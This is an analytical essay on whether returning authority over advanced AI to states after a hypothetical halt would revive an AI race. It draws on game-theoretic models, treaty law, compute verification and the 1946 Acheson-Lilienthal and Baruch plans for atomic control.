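# Would returning authority over AI to sovereign states restart the race that a halt had stopped?

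## What a halt on advanced AI is, and what it means to return authority to states

A halt on advanced AI is an enforced stop to the development of AI systems beyond a set level. People who want one mainly fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its builders intend. Governments could establish a halt by treaty, or, in principle, a single actor with a decisive technical lead could impose one. In either case, authority would return to states if national governments later gained the power to decide whether and how anyone develops advanced AI. Some expect this return to revive the competition that made the halt necessary, while others think no limit on AI can last without the support of states.

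No such halt exists as of December 2026, so the question is hypothetical. On 30 November Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and argued that the US government should have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). Eleven days earlier President Trump had told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Washington and Beijing talk about AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes one modest result, but they still compete for the lead. The question matters even before a halt begins, because governments will want to know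 how a limit ends before they accept it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that some people see the lack of consensus on this point as a barrier to an agreement.

### What a halt restricts

Developers build a modern AI system by training it, which means running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the system's internal settings until its output is useful. The supply of computing power for this, in practice chips and data centres, is called compute. More compute has tended to produce more capable systems, so the obvious limit to set is on the number of operations in a single training run.

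*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The upper limit is low enough that existing models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts the number of models above 10²⁵ at about 30 as of 2025. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones on that scale.

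A halt would cover chips because an outsider can count them more easily than calculations. Training frontier AI models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make. Scher and colleagues would therefore require any group of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

However, a limit on compute alone does not pause AI development, because better data and better algorithms keep increasing capability, as Finke points out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is under the ceiling. A full halt therefore needs limits on research as well as compute. For this reason,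 the MIRI draft also bans some research, chiefly work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The draft calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but treats it as unavoidable here.

### The reasons for stopping everyone at once

The size of the danger remains contested. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. If the danger is real, it would seem to call for caution from each developer, but justifying a halt that binds everybody takes two more claims.

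A race here means competition in which each side advances faster or less safely than it would choose if the others held back. Finke thinks this describes the present, because several companies wish, or claim to wish, to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot without being overtaken. Amodei called his own six-week delay "very substantial", given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that it wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to faster ones. These are the companies' own accounts of their motives, and a firm may have commercial reasons to want rules for its rivals. Both companies still chose to delay, so competition seems to have limited how long they waited without preventing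 the delays altogether.

The other claim is that no side can check whether the others have stopped. Two governments might each be willing to stop if the other did, but carry on because neither can tell whether the other has. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They therefore emphasize verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement.

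AI development can happen without a race. Two countries could, for example, each build advanced AI at a pace they were happy with. Returning authority to states could therefore restart development without restarting the race.

### Two origins, and two meanings of "return"

States keep their authority over AI under a treaty, but they agree on how to use it and may delegate some of it. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs by unanimous consent. A technical body monitors chips and updates the thresholds. Its head can change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency, but council members can veto the body's decisions. For the United States and China, "return" could mean little more than taking back a delegated task or agreeing to end the treaty.

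A country that joined under pressure from the two great powers that founded the agreement would live under limits those powers could amend without its consent. It would keep its legal authority over AI but have little in practice, so returning authority to states might mean more to Brazil or India than to either founder.

The second origin is a pivotal act, which is a single intervention, usually imagined as using advanced AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He first defined it more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that most people picked the phrase up from context without reading the definition. Yudkowsky uses the narrower sense in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he argues that two years after the leading developer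 has AI capable of destroying the world, five others will have it too, so the first must do something to stop the rest. His stock example is "burn all GPUs", GPUs being the chips on which developers train AI. He says he does not advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He also argues that no weak, safely limited AI could carry out a pivotal act. If he is right, whoever performs one has a far more powerful system than any of their rivals.

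The actor enforcing the halt might be a company, one government or a small coalition. Its authority over AI comes from its ability to stop everyone else, not from a grant by other states. Here the holder would literally return authority, which involves handing over both permission and means. If it announces that governments may now decide for themselves but keeps the ability to wreck any data centre it dislikes, those governments have authority only on paper. A real return requires the holder to give up that ability, share it, or bind itself not to use it. If the holder is itself a government, it already has its own authority and probably its own advanced AI, so everyone else would restart from far behind.

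### Three forms of return

Norland and Vesta are two hypothetical rival powers. Norland's AI is about seven months ahead of Vesta's, the gap Finke assumes between the United States and China. For ten years neither country has used more than 10²⁴ operations to train an AI, and a joint inspectorate has set that limit and checked the data centres in both countries. Now the two governments take authority back, which they could do in three ways.

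- **Full return.** Each state sets its own rules and no common limit remains. The inspectorate closes. Norland might train a system at 10²⁷ operations the following year while Vesta keeps the old ceiling as domestic law, and neither owes the other notice or access.
- **Return under common limits.** States run their own AI programmes under agreed, inspected limits. Norland and Vesta might raise the ceiling to 10²⁶, each building what it likes below that, and inspectors would keep visiting.
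- **Return with the halt in force.** Development stays stopped, but states now decide on the halt and enforce it. The ceiling remains at 10²⁴. Norland's regulators and police shut down illegal training in Norland, Vesta's do so in Vesta, and the two governments decide together whether to continue.

The word "together" is important in the last of these. If either government could lift the halt alone, the arrangement would amount to full return with a delay. If both must agree, the arrangement is much like the MIRI treaty, in which the two leading states have the final say from the start. This form therefore changes little if a treaty imposed the halt, but a great deal if a pivotal act did.

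Who has authority over AI development is a separate matter from how much development they allow. Finke uses the term relaxation condition for a condition that, when met, loosens a limit or, in the extreme case of termination, ends it. One candidate is agreement among experts that methods for controlling superintelligence work. If experts agreed, the inspectorate could raise the ceiling, and development would resume without any authority returning to states. If authority instead returned with the halt still in force, states would regain the power to decide, but development would not resume.

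A return of authority is different from the expiry of a treaty. A treaty with a fixed term ends on its date whether or not anyone thinks the danger has passed. If nothing replaces it, Norland and Vesta end up in the same legal position as after a full return, but everyone has known the date for years. Finke points out that developers who are confident that the parties will not renew can spend the last part of the term preparing to expand. Governments that decide on a return can choose when it happens and attach conditions to it, though announcing it long in advance would invite the same preparations.

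Withdrawal is something else again, because it frees one state. If Norland leaves a treaty with many members, Vesta and the rest remain bound, at least on paper, and may dispute whether Norland had the right to go. The law treats the cases differently too. Finke goes through the relevant articles of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties:

- Article 54 lets the parties end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, which is the lawful route to a full return.
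- Article 56 covers treaties that say nothing about exit. A single state may leave one only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.
- Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks a likely case is a country outside the agreement that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

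None of this would settle the terms of a return after a pivotal act, where there may be no treaty to end.

### The two arguments

The argument against returning authority has four premises:

1. After a return, states are free to advance.
2. Advancing pays: each state expects to do better by moving ahead than by holding back.
3. Others cannot catch a breakout in time.
4. Nothing else deters states from advancing.

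*Conclusion:* returning authority restarts the race.

A breakout is an advance beyond an agreed limit, made secretly or too fast for others to respond. "In time" means within the response window, the time others have to detect a breakout and act before it becomes decisive. The argument also assumes that governments do what they think is in their interest, a common assumption in this kind of reasoning that is not always true.

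Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks. If Norland's leaders believe that superintelligence would escape their control, they have no reason to build it, even if they could get there first. MIRI grants that it is in no one's interest to build a machine that goes rogue, but adds that AI short of that brings real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind. So states may be tempted by each advance toward superintelligence, without knowing which one would be fatal. The temptation would be weaker if both governments still took the danger as seriously as they did when they agreed to stop, but ten quiet years might well erode their concern.

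How much the argument depends on premise 3 varies with the form of return. Under full return, there is no agreed limit to break, so the premise rules out only informal restraint, where Norland goes slowly because it can see Vesta going slowly. Under common limits, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise.

The argument for returning authority is shorter:

1. A lasting limit on AI needs both legitimacy and force.
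2. Only states have both.

*Conclusion:* a limit on AI can last only if states hold authority over it.

Legitimacy here means that those bound by the limit accept the right of whoever sets it to do so. Force means police, courts, sanctions and, at the extreme, armies. MIRI's own draft relies on states for force, with intelligence agencies and police to find hidden chips and sanctions for violators. An international agency does not obviously refute premise 2, because it may get both its legitimacy and its force from its members. A company that had carried out a pivotal act would be a harder case. It would have force of a kind, perhaps more than any army, but it is difficult to see where its legitimacy would come from.

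Someone can accept both arguments, because the argument against return is about what states would do once they had authority, while the argument for it is about what it takes to keep a limit going at all. Neither settles whether a return would be good. A lasting limit might be a bad one, and a race might be preferable to permanent rule by whoever performed the pivotal act.

If both arguments are sound for every form of return, a limit fails without states, but giving them authority over it leads them to race. However, the argument for return requires only that states hold authority, which they could do jointly. Return with the halt in force would make premise 1 of the argument against return false for as long as neither government can lift the halt alone and both enforce it at home. Under return with common limits, premise 1 is partly true, and whether the states race depends on premise 3.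 Under full return, premise 1 is entirely true, so Norland and Vesta would avoid a race only if premise 2 or premise 4 were false, or if they showed the kind of informal restraint that premise 3 rules out.

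## Why states free to advance would race, and when an agreement between them can hold

Premise 1 of the argument against return, that states are free to advance, plainly holds under full return. It also applies to the other two forms more than it first appears. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the absence of any authority above states that could make and enforce law between them. Even leaders who sincerely accept a limit cannot bind their successors to it. Norland and Vesta may need each other's consent to lift a halt lawfully, but either can break it alone. Neither could do so while an outside actor with overwhelming power enforced it.

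A government that is free to advance does not necessarily have a reason to. Whether advancing would benefit it, which is premise 2, depends on how much each government fears the technology and on what it expects the other to do.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in a race that none of them wants. Jervis calls the cause the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so it was a threat to them whatever the British intended.

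AI could create the same problem. Suppose Norland trains a system to find and repair weak points in its own power grid. The same system can probably find weak points in Vesta's. Norland cannot prove that it will never use the system that way, so Vesta trains a system of its own, which alarms Norland. Both countries then have more dangerous AI than they wanted, and neither is safer.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attacking is easier than defending. When defence has the advantage, a state can wait and see, because a rival's head start will not ruin it, but when attack is easier it must react to the first ambiguous sign. Beliefs about this balance matter even when they are wrong. Before 1914, most European leaders expected a short war and thought that whoever moved first would gain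 an insurmountable advantage. These beliefs added to the pressure to strike before trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Likewise, a shared belief that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage is enough to cause a race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are hopeful that dangerous AI can be distinguished from ordinary AI, because they think a project to build superintelligence would look quite different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy. That seems right while the ceiling is far below the frontier, because a giant secret training run then has no innocent explanation. It is harder to believe under common limits, because Norland and Vesta would both be legally training large general-purpose systems, any of which an army might use as well as a hospital.

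### Which game the two states are in

Game theorists study choices like these by ranking the four possible outcomes for each player: both hold back, both advance, only that player advances, or only the other does.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state likes advancing alone best and holding back alone least, and it prefers mutual restraint to a race. Advancing is therefore the better choice whatever the other state does, so both advance and end up worse off than if both had held back. Promises do not help, because each state has a reason to break them.

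In an assurance game, each state prefers mutual restraint even to advancing alone. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together all eat well, but a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase one himself. Each state likewise does best by doing what it expects the others to do, so both restraint and racing can be stable. The obstacle to restraint is distrust, which inspection can reduce.

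In the game of Chicken, a race is the worst outcome for both states. Each would like to advance alone but will stop if it is sure the other won't, so each tries to look as if it cannot stop.

Premise 2 is true in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state gains by advancing whatever the other does. In an assurance game, a state gains by advancing only if it expects the other to advance, and in Chicken only if it expects the other to hold back.

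Governments can misread which game they are in. Jervis cites a 1903 memo in which the British army weighed what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, but never considered that neither might. Leaders coming out of a long halt could hardly overlook mutual restraint, since they would have practised it for years.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security by its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's. By this measure, a country that pauses while its rival continues always loses, however dangerous the AI is, because the formula leaves out that danger. The paper justifies the omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and AI itself as a future one. Leaders under pressure may well think that way, but the formula assumes premise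 2 rather than supporting it.

Katzke and Futerman think that people who want to race draw the wrong conclusion from their usual assumption, that superintelligence would overpower any army on earth. If so, a superintelligence that escaped control would also overpower the army of the country that built it. A rival that saw the project coming might attack first, and whoever ran the project would gain enormous power at home. A government that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint to racing, which makes the situation an assurance game, or in their words a "trust dilemma". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes a rival more likely to race too, so the gain from racing is smaller than it appears.

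I find this persuasive against a leader who thinks superintelligence would be both decisive and hard to control. But a leader who is confident of controlling it can still consistently want to race. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

How afraid would governments have to be? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, work this out for two states that each either pause or race. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, their formulas give the following for two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible (my arithmetic):

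- If the catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, both a mutual pause and a race are stable, as in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

Improving the loser's position makes a mutual pause much easier to sustain. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the cost at which the pause becomes stable falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. So an agreement to share the benefits of AI could reduce how much fear is needed to keep the pause stable.

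For any government, the loss from human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times the possible gain from winning. But governments act on the risk they perceive, and one that thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero will not be deterred by its severity.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players deciding how early to deploy a dangerous technology when a catastrophe would hurt them all equally. The cost of catastrophe appears on both sides of each player's calculation, so it cancels out. In this model, more danger does not deter anyone, and it even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss.

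The disagreement is about whether a state makes a catastrophe less likely by holding back. If Norland expects Vesta to build the dangerous system anyway, holding back makes Norland little safer, so it has only the prize to weigh. If Norland's restraint keeps Vesta from building the system, Norland has to weigh the danger too. A working halt creates this second situation, and fully returning authority to the states ends it unless the two governments find another way to make their choices depend on each other.

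### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that nobody can call off. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability, up to some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended; if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets a payoff between 0 and 1, which falls as enmity between the teams rises and reaches 0 at full enmity.

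The table below applies their formulas to a case where the maximum capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The percentages are calculated from the model and are not forecasts.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
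| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer in this model. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know nothing. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, so it cuts corners if its rival is close behind. Without that information, it would have no reason to think the race was close.

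A race between states might therefore be safer than the one the halt stopped, if each government merged its companies into a single programme. Two teams would then replace half a dozen. But a full return of authority would also let every other country that could buy enough chips join the race, so the number of teams could rise.

By this reasoning, years of inspection would make a race after a full return of authority more dangerous, because Norland and Vesta would know exactly how close they were. That is a poor argument against inspection while a limit lasts, because the teams in the model cannot agree to stop and so have no agreement to check.

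### When an agreement can hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the possibility of an agreement. The model is a test for deals such as Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause, but it also fits a return with the halt in force. At each review date, two governments either comply or secretly advance. With Norland as the leader and Vesta as the follower, the payoffs are as follows, Norland's first:

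| | Vesta pauses | Vesta advances |
|---|---|---|
| Norland pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Norland advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan builds these numbers from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control another 4, which the two split equally unless one of them breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. So:

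- **Cooperation:** 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- **Unanswered breakout:** 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- **Contested race:** 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- **Waiting while the rival advances:** 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The payoffs are illustrative. Gan chose all the national values for the example and says that no evidence guides those of survival and control. The order of the payoffs matters because it makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although both could have had 2.5.

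Monitoring makes cheating less attractive. If inspectors catch Vesta advancing in time, Norland restarts its own programme, and Vesta gets the 1.0 of a contested race instead of 3.2. Norland's threat to restart is credible because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, Vesta no longer gains by cheating, which is then worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. With a response window of twelve months, reaching that chance requires inspectors to work at a rate that would uncover a secret programme in about 31 months or less on average.

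The amount of monitoring also has an upper limit, because each country has to pay for it. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on inspectors. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each finding per month that it would produce against a cheat, so each country will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings per month.

An agreement is possible only if the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than the countries will pay. The shorter the window, the harder inspectors have to work to reach 32% before it closes. At 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, enough monitoring costs exactly as much as the countries will pay. If the actual window is shorter, both governments would rather race than pay for enough inspection.

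Even an agreement that passes this test is not very secure, because at the lower bound a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, which deters governments only if they calculate as the model assumes. By my arithmetic, cutting the success rate to 10% with a twelve-month window would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the two countries are willing to buy.

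Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both governments have signed and paid, because if Norland expects Vesta to advance, Norland does better to advance too. The model therefore shows the conditions under which restraint can last, but it doesn't predict that restraint will last.

### Why time runs out

A separate part of Gan's model determines the length of the window. Vesta starts six months behind Norland and makes progress through its own research and by picking up Norland's ideas. Those ideas account for 81% of its progress at first but run short as it closes the gap, so Vesta needs twelve months to catch up if Norland has stopped.

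Gan assumes that the stock of compute doubles every six months, including during the pause. Neither country uses the new chips to train better systems while it complies, but either could use them to cheat, and a secret programme that starts later would have more of them. Vesta's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two years, even though its visible lag has not changed. The catch-up time passes the critical window at month 18.9. At month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get by racing.

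That date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if Norland needs two months to restart after a warning, or if compute doubles every three months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because keeping the agreement becomes safer and so more valuable.

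Rivals that are more alike have less time. If Vesta had as much compute as Norland and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline cost of monitoring. If the two were also equal in capability, a breakout would put the cheat ahead at once, and whether they could cooperate would depend on how large a lead is decisive. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes twelve months' worth of full-speed progress, but it could not begin if six months' worth is enough.

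Gan's argument relies heavily on the assumption that Vesta's breakout is decisive once Vesta overtakes the paused Norland. But in the model's own scenario, Norland restarts on schedule and still reaches AI better than top human experts first, at month 39.6. If getting there first is what matters, Vesta's breakout would not be decisive. Timing matters as much as Gan suggests only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps as a means of coercion.

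The game also covers only one review at a time. Jervis notes that players who expect to meet again indefinitely have more reason to cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma, and that splitting one large bargain into many small ones limits what anybody can lose. Gan agrees that repeated renewal could help. I would not rely on this too heavily, because a decisive breakout would end the series of reviews.

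### How danger changes the temptation

Gan's formula also shows what happens as AI becomes safer or more dangerous. Only the first row of this table comes from the paper. The other rows use the same formula and change only the chances of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe if none, one or both advance | Cooperation | Breakout | Race | Waiting | Critical window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.9 months |
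| 2%, 5%, 10% | 2.74 | 3.95 | 1.90 | 0.75 | about 29 months |
| 10%, 35%, 40% | 2.5 | 2.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 | none needed |
| 10%, 20%, 60% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | no window is enough |

When AI is much safer, as in the second row, every outcome improves, but a breakout improves more than cooperation does, so racing becomes more tempting. A race also becomes less deadly, so the threat of a race deters less, and the two countries will give up less to avoid it. They would need a window of about 29 months, but the window in the model is twelve months at most.

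Gan's own simulations support this. They take their risks from the scenario, in which full-speed AI development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance is 25% instead, cooperation at the baseline cost of monitoring ends almost immediately, at month 0.1.

In the third row, a country that advances alone runs nearly the same risk as two that race, as might happen if most of the danger came from the first system anyone builds. Advancing alone is then worth slightly less than cooperating, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. This change occurs when a lone racer's risk reaches 34%. Neither country has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other, so they need monitoring only for reassurance. But if Norland expects Vesta to race, racing is still worth more to Norland than waiting (1.0 versus 0.45).

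A more dangerous race does not always help an agreement hold. In the last row, a race is so deadly that Norland would rather let Vesta win than restart, and Vesta knows it, which makes this a game of Chicken. However quickly inspectors find the secret programme, Norland will not act on it. The same thing happens in Gan's simulations at the 75% level, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Norland's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the window is too short. An agreement that relies on the threat of a race therefore needs the race to be bad enough that states want to avoid it, but not so bad that no state would ever start one.

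### What a long halt would do to the causes of the race

A halt should improve safety knowledge more than anything else, provided that its limits on research leave room for work on safety. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% when both countries race from the start to 27% after a twelve-month joint pause and 7% after 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish the process also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the follower carries on, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%. A race after a successful halt could still be much less deadly than the race before it, but by the arithmetic above it would also be more tempting. Progress on safety therefore weakens both the case for keeping the halt and the agreement that maintains it.

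Concern about the danger could grow or fade during a halt. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments founded. But all of this happened while AI was visibly advancing, and concern could fade over years without such progress, especially among leaders who never saw the first race. On the other hand, safety research might find evidence that the danger was worse than people thought. On balance I expect the fear to fade, but this is a guess.

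The gap between Norland and Vesta stays the same during Gan's pause because both countries stop advancing and stop adopting each other's ideas. In a real ten-year halt, some ideas would probably still spread. If Vesta learns what Norland knew at the start, the two become more alike, which shortens the response window in Gan's model and, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, leaves the leader less room for precautions. A very wide gap is also unsafe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader far ahead has room to pause, but a distant follower may still race for a small chance of overtaking it. By their formulas, the follower in the example above stops racing against a paused leader only if the loss from catastrophe exceeds about 4.2, compared with 1.6 for a follower equal to the leader. This situation could arise after a government had carried out a pivotal act, kept its own AI and told everyone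 else that they were free to build.

Chips might matter most, but their effect depends heavily on how the halt worked. In Gan's argument, the window shrinks because compute grows during the pause. If the halt stopped chip production, the window would be as long after ten years as on the first day. If production continued, the window would have been shrinking even while an outside actor maintained the halt and nobody needed to track it. States that took over in the tenth year would then start their agreement with a shorter window.

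In the baseline example, time runs out when compute has grown about ninefold. At Gan's assumed rate, that takes 18.9 months. If compute doubled every two years, it would take about six years. For a ten-year halt to stay within the limit, compute could double no more than about once every three years. This is my own rough arithmetic, with everything else in the model unchanged. Gan's assumed rate could hardly last for ten years, since it would multiply the world's compute by a million. If it did, the window for two equal countries would shrink from twelve months to about half a day.

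A halt on training does not by itself stop anyone from making chips. MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring of chips but does not limit their number, and people would still want chips to run existing models. A halt meant to end with states in charge would therefore need a cap on the total stock, or at least on its growth, well before states regained authority. If a pivotal act instead destroyed the chips, as in Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs, states would regain authority with very little to train on. Until the factories were running again, each state would have longer to respond to a breakout.

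## Whether inspectors can check AI programmes that states run themselves

Premise 3 of the argument against return is that others cannot catch a breakout in time. In Gan's model, with a response window of a year, inspectors would need to uncover a secret programme in about 31 months or less on average. Whether real inspectors could do this depends on what they have to look for and how much inspected states let them see. Governments first faced this problem with the atomic bomb, and an early American study concluded that inspection alone would fail if states ran the programmes themselves.

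### The case against inspection in 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control them. The committee appointed five consultants, including David Lilienthal, their chairman, who ran a large public power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by looking for an inspection system that would provide security, but concluded unanimously that no system relying on inspection alone could do so.

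Their argument starts from the fact that a country that wants atomic power mines the same uranium and builds many of the same plants as a country that wants bombs. Inspectors who find a reactor therefore learn little about its purpose. They would have to follow the material through every stage and make sure nobody diverted it.

The consultants expected national rivalry to make inspection impossible. If each country runs its own plants, its neighbours know that only a promise and some inspectors keep it from using them to make a bomb. Fear that a neighbour will cheat is a reason to start a secret programme. Inspection therefore has to be extremely thorough. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues thought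 Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

They also expected inspectors to fall behind the technology, because good scientists would not want to spend their careers auditing other people's work. An agency that only policed would soon know less than the people it inspected, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on.

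The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed moving the dangerous work from states to an international authority, which would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and would do the research on atomic explosives itself. States and companies could still run whatever seemed safe, such as small research reactors. Inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's purpose. If only the authority may mine uranium, a national mine is a "red light" whatever its owner plans to do with the ore.

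The report also required that warnings come early enough for other nations to act. It estimated that a country diverting fuel from one "safe" power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. That estimate assumed the authority could treat the fuel to make it unsuitable for weapons, a method still unproven 25 years later. The consultants did warn that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move. A ceiling on AI training has the same problem, because the safe level changes as algorithms improve.

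This reasoning counts against some ways of returning authority over AI to states more than others. The consultants needed an international owner because the world wanted atomic energy and somebody had to do the dangerous work of producing it. Under a halt, nobody does that work. If Norland and Vesta keep the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, a run of 10²⁷ in either country is a warning sign in itself, even without an international owner.

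If they instead raise the ceiling to 10²⁶ and each builds its own systems, they come much closer to the situation the consultants thought hopeless. A run of 10²⁷ would still be illegal, but the machines and staff it needs would already be working on legal projects.

### What happened to the plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate for the United States. In June 1946 Baruch presented the United Nations with a version of the plan that put more weight on enforcement. *The Baruch Plan*, the text of his speech, calls for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a punishment, and Baruch wanted to remove that right in cases involving atomic energy. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from the Australian foreign minister, also contains his key sentence on the veto: "There must be no veto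 to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

The Soviet Union objected that the plan violated its sovereignty. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, argued that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to a March 1947 press report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone signed a treaty on control, whereas the American plan let it keep them until the authority was working.

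On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

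The Soviet Union did not reject all inspection. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables in which Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. He may not have wanted an agreement at all, since in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

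The rejection of international ownership suggests that a state that is behind will be reluctant to freeze its programme while its rival keeps the weapon. Vesta could object for the same reason to any AI agreement that let Norland keep using more capable systems while Vesta could not build its own. The rejection is not evidence about whether international ownership would have worked, because nobody tried it.

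### Inspection of reactors that states own

Supporters of international ownership continued to defend it after the deadlock. According to a United Nations record, one told the General Assembly that if states kept the plants and materials, inspection could be no more reliable than those states' good faith. Governments later left the plants under national control.

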